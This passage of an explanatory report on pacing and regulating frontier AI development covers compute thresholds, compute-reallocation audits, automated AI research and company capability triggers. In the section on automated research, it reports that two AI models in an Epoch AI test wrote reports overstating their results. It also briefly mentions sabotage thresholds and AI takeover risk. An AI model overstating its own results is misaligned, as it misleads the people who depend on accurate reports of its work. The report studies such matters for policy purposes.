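If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, efficiency improves about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold gain to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

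Larger training runs contributed even more than better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. That is about 2 doublings a year, compared with about 1.5 from better methods.

The same paper questions whether methods really improve at a steady rate over time. It compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. This happens when the loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. If β, the exponent in the scaling law, is β₁ for LSTMs and β₂ for transformers, then

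gain = (compute an LSTM needs) / (compute C a transformer needs) ∝ C^(β₂/β₁ − 1)

Suppose β₂ is 20% larger than β₁. A gain of 5 at 10²⁰ FLOP then becomes a gain of 50 at 10²⁵ FLOP, even if nobody invents anything in between. Someone who plotted progress by date would credit the increase to new ideas, when it came from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress, though it does so partly by extrapolating from its own experiments and combining them with other people's estimates.

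If methods improve threefold a year at every scale, a limit on training compute weakens quickly. A result that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's run, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ three years later. If most of the gains appear only in large runs, a limit on compute would also slow the improvement in methods, and small developers would benefit less from what large ones discover. Barnett's catalogue of pretraining improvements gives some support to this second possibility, since the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive improvements doubled every year.

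### The case for restricting research

Researchers can keep improving training methods even while training runs are limited. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the resulting stock of better methods that nobody has yet used at full scale a "software overhang". At the rate Ho and colleagues found, a one-year delay would make the next approved run as effective as one using nearly three times the compute with the older methods. That run could bring a sudden jump in ability, and a rival government could steal the methods in the meantime. Lifland, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, therefore wants to slow the research itself. He describes his confidence in these arguments as medium.

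A more extreme possibility is that someone working with small models discovers a method so efficient that ordinary hardware is enough to train a dangerous system. Inspecting large data centres would not catch this, and nobody could withdraw the method once it was public. The evidence on scale makes such a discovery seem less likely, but it covers only the methods found so far. For reasons like these, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would restrict some research as well as large training runs.

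### The case against

Controls on ideas would reach much further into people's lives than controls on data centres. American law restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapon design, but the rule affects a small community, many of whom work for the government. AI researchers work in universities, in companies and at home in most countries, and they have published much of what they know. To enforce a ban, a government would have to police papers, lectures and private conversations. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI systems were. If only one country restricted what its researchers could share, others would have more reason to do the research themselves.

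A ban would also need a definition of the forbidden research, and a useful one is hard to write. For example, researchers developed training on human raters' preferences partly to make AI systems pursue what people want, and it then became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. A rule against any research that makes models more capable would have prohibited this work too, but an exemption for safety research would have given companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

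A ban on AI research could defeat its own purpose by stopping safety research. Researchers who study how models deceive their users, or how to monitor them, often need to train and modify strong models. These objections are strong enough to rule out a general ban, but they are much weaker against a limit on the compute that large companies use for AI research, which would not affect a mathematician working at a whiteboard. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a limit of this kind over six-month pauses in training or a moratorium on data centres.

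### How much research AI can do

Companies already use each model to help develop the next. If the new model is better at research, it may help produce an even better one sooner. This feedback is the main reason to consider AI research dangerous even when every experiment is harmless.

The Washington think tank IFP divides the abilities needed for AI research into software engineering and "research taste", judgement about which experiments are worth doing. AI is clearly stronger at software engineering. The length of engineering tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 7 months, and Anthropic found that its models significantly outperformed people at speeding up a training program within the same time limit.

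AI models do worse on tests of judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

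In one experiment at Anthropic, by contrast, the company's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. According to IFP, they improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, 5 to 7 days. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own models, and two people are a small control group. Still, the result shows that models can sometimes do well when they choose the hypotheses themselves. Nobody has yet shown that they can do so reliably across the problems a leading developer faces.

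It is also unclear how much AI has already accelerated progress. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's measurements showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of general ability. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models also points to faster progress. Automated research is a plausible cause, but so are more reinforcement learning and higher spending on experiments.

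Simple arithmetic helps explain why companies can hand most of their coding to AI without a comparable jump in the speed of research. Suppose AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual pace. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does the automated work 100 times faster (s = 100), automating half the work gives an overall speed-up of about 2, automating 90% gives about 9, and automating 99% gives about 50. The last few tasks therefore matter most. At Anthropic, Claude led only about a quarter of the research in August 2026, so people were still slowing much of the work. Experiments also have to wait for chips, however many AI researchers there are.

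Forecasts of full automation are correspondingly uncertain. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028, and IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for instance if developers run short of data or if skill at checkable problems doesn't carry over to messier ones.

If progress sped up sharply, defenders would have less time to prepare for each new ability, and staff would have less time to examine each model before it helped build another. IFP gives the example of jumps in hacking ability like the one Claude Mythos brought, but happening every week or every day. A company could also gain a large, secret lead over everyone else. IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to assess on current evidence, and recommends preparing to slow only the most dangerous kinds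 of automated research.

### Separating capabilities work from other work

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, or control its speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August proposal from AI Futures Project, includes the blunt option of making companies use all their compute for inference for a time. Finer controls require distinguishing capabilities work, which makes models more capable, from everything else a company does.

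Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition of capabilities activities. Restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, companies should not be able to avoid the restriction by redescribing their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and for serving customers, because customer access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

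Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a harmful one, and they do not try to predict whether each project will improve a model. If companies and auditors could not agree on the exemptions, Westover and Sheffield would drop those for narrow safety research or product development. This would make the rule harder to evade but bring back part of the burden on safety research. The rule also ignores projects that use very little compute, so it would miss an important idea developed with hardly any.

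### A plan to reallocate compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the distinction into a procedure with four steps, followed by a limit:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research, it also records the code and data. For inference, it records the model and whether the output feeds into training. If an agent starts another job, the record links the two.
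2. **Classification.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, estimates how much capacity is idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects, for example 30, that it classed as non-capabilities work.
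4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Once outsiders can trust the figures, the company moves compute away from capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, its share falls from 66% to 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
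| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% appears to combine 64% for research and development with 2% for customer requests whose outputs later help to train a model. Including those requests closes a loophole, since a company could otherwise generate training data and classify the work as customer service.

Limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities work slows a growing company but doesn't stop it. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, its capabilities work would be using as much compute as before the limit after about ten months, and would stay about ten months behind where it would otherwise have been. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of self-reinforcing AI progress, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent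 an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting agreement in place.

They also admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. A company might run experiments on chips outside the audit or classify capabilities work as something else. Staff could misclassify work without outright lying, by giving every doubtful project the convenient label. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives. The log would also contain no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them.

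The random sample helps detect false labels. If the company draws projects in proportion to the compute they use, and 10% of the supposedly harmless compute is really used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But a reader still has to recognise it from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using the permitted 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. That error would be tolerable if the rule were meant to slow research, but not if it were meant to stop it. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

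### Limiting the model instead of the compute

A government could instead restrict which models do the research, without limiting how much is done. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe two ways to do this. A lag lets a company use only models above a certain age for AI research, and a freeze excludes models above a certain level of ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related waiting period in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland and Dean slightly favour a compute cap because it slows progress immediately, but would ideally combine it with a lag or freeze for the longer term.

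A lag fits the 1946 reasoning well because it applies to the one step that makes AI research self-reinforcing. But it is no easier to verify than a compute cap. Lifland points out that an inspector would have to check that no chips inside the company were running the restricted model, that the version sold to customers was not doing the company's research, and that the company was not using a competitor's newer model instead. These checks require much the same records as a cap does.

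Cutting capabilities research may not be the most efficient way to free compute for more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Compute for extra safety research can come from customers, which reduces current service, or from capabilities research, which delays better services. In the baseline case, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk was lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better.

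That result challenges Dean and Larsen's plan, under which most of the freed compute goes to customers. But the model relies on assumed values for the risk and for the return on safety research, and nobody knows either. If extra chips do little to make AI safer, the time gained by slower research matters more. Gan also finds that little is lost by committing compute to safety before anyone knows which methods will work, unless the safety work itself advances capabilities. The economic case for the plan therefore depends on separating safety work from capabilities work, which Westover and Sheffield found very hard to do.

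### The four questions

| Question | Research on better methods | Large-scale capabilities research led by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary to a dangerous system? | Not always, because more compute can often make up for older methods | No, people can still lead the research |
| Product dangerous, at once or after slight alteration? | Rarely, since a method also needs chips, data and a training run | Yes, if it produces a strong model |
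| Safe whatever the operator wants? | No, others can use a published method for any purpose | No, the operator may lose track of what the systems are building |
| Harmless below some amount? | Usually, if most gains depend on scale | Probably, but nobody knows the amount |

AI research as a whole should not be classed as intrinsically dangerous. Most of it resembles the physics and engineering that the board left free, and a better training method is much further from a catastrophe than a bomb design is from a bomb. A method that let ordinary computers train a strong model would be an exception, but no one drafting an agreement could identify it in advance by its subject.

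Large-scale research led by AI is a better candidate for the label "intrinsically dangerous", because it can use a strong model to build a stronger one faster than people can check the result. Tests in 2026 suggest that models still need people to choose and judge much of the work, so the label would be premature for the research companies do now. It would fit once a company's AI systems could develop a new model from idea to finished weights with little human help. That could happen quickly and inside a single company, so governments would need records of who uses which model, and how much compute they use, before they needed to limit the research.

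## Drawing the line by training compute

Pretraining and reinforcement learning are worrying mainly in large runs on strong models, so a rule needs to separate those runs from the rest. Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or prohibition applies.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with ability and has several practical advantages.

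A developer can calculate it cheaply, in two ways. The first section of this report multiplied parameters by tokens. The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × running time × share of peak speed achieved

The first section rearranged this formula to find that 20,000 chips would need twelve weeks to train its 400-billion-parameter example, a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In real runs the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre. The study recommends that developers report both so that a regulator can look for a mismatch. An error of that size is tolerable for a rough filter, since the training compute of leading models doubles about every five months.

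Developers also know early how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, a company can be reasonably certain that it will cross a threshold. Test scores are available only after a model is trained, and user numbers only after release. However, a regulator notified before training has no finished model to assess.

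Finally, compute separates a few rich developers from everyone else. At the middle rates used in the first section, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $220 million. Heim and Koessler estimate $7 million and $70 million, using a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic. On either estimate, a university department or small start-up would rarely spend enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

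### The thresholds now in law

The European Union has two lines. The first comes from European Commission guidelines, which class a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation and comply with copyright law. The Stack reported that when the guidelines came out in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be.

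The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

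Under a separate rule, people who alter someone else's model become providers only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This exempts ordinary fine-tuning. The rule could cover a company that used as much compute on reinforcement learning as Cursor did on Composer 1.5, if the company had started from another firm's model.

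The American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, report how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, and New York has since copied its structure, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states place duties on every developer whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and heavier duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million.

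The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, but not to firms that only use one. All developers it covers must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

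Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state laws face some federal opposition, since an order of December 2025 directed agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to the law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

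DeepSeek-R1 shows how differently these lines treat one model. Scher and colleagues put its training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | In use since August 2025 | Above, at 40 times the line |
| EU guidelines, modified model | One third of the original compute | In use since August 2025 | A modifier becomes a provider above about 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
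| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | Below, at 40% of the line |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Below, at 4% |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Below, at 4% |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Below, at 4% |

R1 was close to the leading models when DeepSeek released it, yet it falls below every threshold meant for the most capable models. The 400-billion-parameter example would be presumed risky under EU rules but would not be regulated by these California laws. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is above all the thresholds.

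These thresholds require developers to report, test and secure their models, but none of them prohibits a training run. An intrinsically dangerous activity would need international control, which is much stricter.

### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as the previous section described. If the need falls threefold a year, then

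compute needed after t years = compute needed today / 3ᵗ

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² after 4.2 years. At the first section's rates, the cost would fall from about $2.2 million to $22,000. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, and this improvement would cut the cost further, to roughly $5,600.

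Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 5 to 14 months, so the hundredfold fall would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Even the slowest of these rates would undermine a compute threshold fixed in a treaty meant to last for decades.

A legislature can update the number, but first it has to decide which way to move it. To keep catching only the leading models, it would have to raise the line about fivefold a year, in step with the largest runs. To keep catching every model with a given ability, it would have to lower the line threefold a year. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the two policies soon diverge:

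| Years from now | Line that follows the leading models | Line that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that moves with the leading models. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ now and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 5 × 10²⁵ if Grok 4's is still the largest. Without such updates, regulators could face far more models than they can examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

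A rising threshold suits a regulator with limited staff who wants to learn what is coming. An agreement to prevent a dangerous capability would need a falling threshold, because the capability remains dangerous after it becomes cheap to develop. A falling threshold would reach more developers every year and eventually cover training runs that a small firm could afford. Erben and colleagues consider lowering the European threshold a last resort, partly because a lower one would also cover many old models.

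The case for lowering the compute threshold can weaken over time as society adapts to an AI ability, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise a threshold. As with open weights, this applies more to hacking than to engineered pathogens.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail. No government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can say that a given threshold sits just below a dangerous scale. Some harms that grow with model size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised training data, already occur far below both thresholds.

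Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. This is a stronger argument against counting parameters than against counting FLOP. By the formula in the first section, a model with a twentieth of the parameters uses as much compute if it trains on twenty times the text. But Hooker also attributes the gains to better data and training techniques, which do weaken the link between compute and ability.

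Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only loosely linked to risk. Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts ability and ability predicts risk, but each step is imperfect. They defend compute thresholds as an initial filter that regulators can use to pick out models for closer testing, with decisions about safeguards based on those tests. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. American environmental regulators check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before they assess the risk in full, and the EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

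A threshold can tolerate mistakes if the requirements it triggers are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration, where including a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

Erben and colleagues answer each of Hooker's objections. They argue that regular reviews would keep the threshold current, and that aiming to cover the 10 to 20 leading models would justify the number chosen. The Commission could also use its power to designate smaller models that are unusually capable for their size.

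The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hooker also proposes a moving line, set at a percentile of the models released each year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. But both versions of a moving line are relative, so they would catch roughly the same number or share of models in a year when every new model was harmless as in a year when most were dangerous. This makes a moving line a sensible way to assign inspectors but a poor basis for a ban.

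The designation power is also limited in practice, because the Commission can't act until somebody notices that a small model is dangerous, and the compute figure won't reveal that. The reply to Hooker therefore works for the duties in current law, but much of it would not apply to a treaty that used compute to decide what nobody may build, where the wrong threshold could allow a catastrophe or ban useful products.

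### What the total should include

Participants in the 2024 debate assumed that pretraining accounted for nearly all training compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and developers repeat it many times. That advice is now out of date, because reinforcement learning took more chip-hours than pretraining in two of the models Lambert compared.

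Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 7 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The model crosses 10²⁶ FLOP only if the law counts both. New York's law explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An explanatory passage in the EU's Act covers everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data for many models and an auditor can rarely tell which model generated it.

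Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept the same pretrained model and greatly improved it through post-training that used little compute, because ability would rise while total training compute barely changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. If OpenAI did build o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, a developer has since made such improvements to a single pretrained model. The condition that total compute barely changes has been only partly met, because leading companies now use a lot of compute for post-training, and a complete count would include it.

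Even a complete count of training compute leaves out some sources of ability. A model below a threshold can match one above it if its developer has better methods or its users use more compute for inference. The main threshold rules do not count inference compute, and adding it would not be simple because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

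### Checking what the chips are doing

Current laws rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures. A regulator can compare the two estimates described above, but a developer that lied consistently would pass that check. Cloud companies could provide outside evidence, since their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. However, about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own the data centres they use.

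These gaps matter less for domestic law, where whistleblowers and the threat of fines also discourage lying. But rival governments would want to detect undeclared training runs. To do that, their inspectors would have to find the data centre and then work out whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

Pretraining uses hardware in a fairly distinctive way. Thousands of chips with very fast connections run one job for weeks, drawing steady power, whereas a company running a model for customers can divide the work among smaller groups of chips in different places. Ansari describes software that used measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

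That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to deceive it. Accuracy of 95% can also produce many false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag nine or ten training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Power use alone is even less informative, because it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

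Reinforcement learning is harder for an inspector to detect, because most of its computation is inference, which looks like serving paying customers. It becomes training when the developer uses the results to update the weights, possibly on other chips in another building. The developer then has to keep sending the updated weights, perhaps a terabyte at a time, back to the chips running inference, and this traffic can help reveal the training. But companies also send out new weights when they replace the models they sell, so an inspector would need records of where the outputs went and when the weights changed.

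Decentralised training divides one run among several sites, so the size of any one site becomes weaker evidence of a large run. The run's total operations still count towards a legal threshold. The revoked American order also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind used in the example. At a quarter of its peak speed, a cluster at that threshold would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days. A rule of this kind works best when developers gather their chips in one place. Hyperdimensional's commentary *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that decentralised training could complicate thresholds. Ansari notes that the identification software becomes less accurate when a run spans several cloud companies.

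Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that companies were still planning ever larger single clusters, so the largest pretraining runs are probably still easy to notice for now. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because separate copies of a model can attempt tasks without constantly exchanging data.

The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but these are designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year, it would by then be 400 to 6,600 times lower than today. Until such meters exist, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing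 physical access to the chips.

### Which stages a compute line can sort

A threshold on training compute works for some stages of development and is irrelevant to others:

| Activity | Can training compute pick out the dangerous cases? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining general-purpose models | Roughly, if the line falls as methods improve |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Only if the total includes it and inspectors can see the records |
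| Small-scale fine-tuning and distillation | No, the runs are too small |
| Releasing weights | Only as a first guess about how strong the model is |
| Scaffolding and use | No, they involve no training |
| Research on better methods | No, this needs a limit on a company's research compute as a whole |
| Small biological models | Poorly, because the content of the data matters more |

The revoked American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even that would have missed the largest protein model described earlier, whose pretraining cost about $19,000. At the rates given in the first section, that sum buys well under 10²³ FLOP.

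For general-purpose models, a compute line is a reasonable way to decide whose runs to inspect. Choosing a line above which to ban training is harder. A ban above 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the leading models of its time. A ban above 10²⁴ would have stopped both R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the public has used without any known catastrophe. A government might accept that loss in return for a wide safety margin, but if it wanted to prohibit only dangerous models, it would have to test what each model can do.

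## Drawing the line by capability

A compute threshold can miss a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was more capable than expected from the amount of compute used to train it. A capability trigger avoids this because it is based on tests of the model itself. A duty or prohibition takes effect if the tests show that the model has a specified ability, or if testers can no longer rule it out. Reinforcement learning, staff use and publication are then controlled only for models above the line.

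### How the companies' triggers work

Leading developers already apply such triggers under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks typically state when the company will test its models and commit it to testing for the full extent of their abilities. They also describe when the company would halt development because a model had gained a worrying ability before the safeguards for it were ready.

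Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds. The lower of its two weapons thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The higher one covers models that could replace the few experts able to develop a new type. Another threshold covers models with enough access and skill at deception to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

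Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. If a normal year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, the result is a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' progress, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to this threshold but does not establish that automation is the cause.

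OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* guards against harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the framework's two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels", so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches one.

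| Company | What it tests for | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Before internal deployment, with regular reports on overall risk | Filters on use, tighter security, monitoring and a published case that the risk is low |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | During development and before release | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
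| Google DeepMind | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research | Regularly, with early alerts | Tighter security, and a safety case before release |

None of these triggers automatically ends a model's development. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and Anthropic's argument about competitors is a reason to want a trigger that binds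 every developer.

### Measuring an ability too late

An inspector in 1946 could have closed a plutonium plant before it produced anything. A capability trigger takes effect later, because testers can measure an ability only once a model has it. The trigger can restrict what the developer does next, but by then the weights exist and someone could steal them.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of this sequence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions, and restarted a large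 one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

The trigger therefore slowed later training but could not prevent the run that had produced the ability. OpenAI was also still deciding how to respond. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the framework did not yet specify what a Critical rating would require.

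Pausing a training run at intervals to test the model would give earlier warning. During pretraining, however, the model does not yet follow instructions reliably or use tools, so a fair test requires post-training a copy each time. Tests during reinforcement learning are more informative, but an ability that emerges between two tests already exists by the time of the second.

The alternative is to forecast. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective scale grows fifteenfold a year, and the buffer lasts

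12 × ln 6 / ln 15 ≈ 8 months.

That forecast would be a useful warning if it were dependable. But in October 2024 Anthropic admitted in its policy updates (2026) that it could not make such predictions confidently and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now lists a possible sudden change with scale among the limits of its assessment.

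OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is a partial remedy, because a threshold triggered by suspicion takes effect earlier than one that requires proof. But every strong model eventually comes under suspicion. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, although it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

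### Finding the most a model can do

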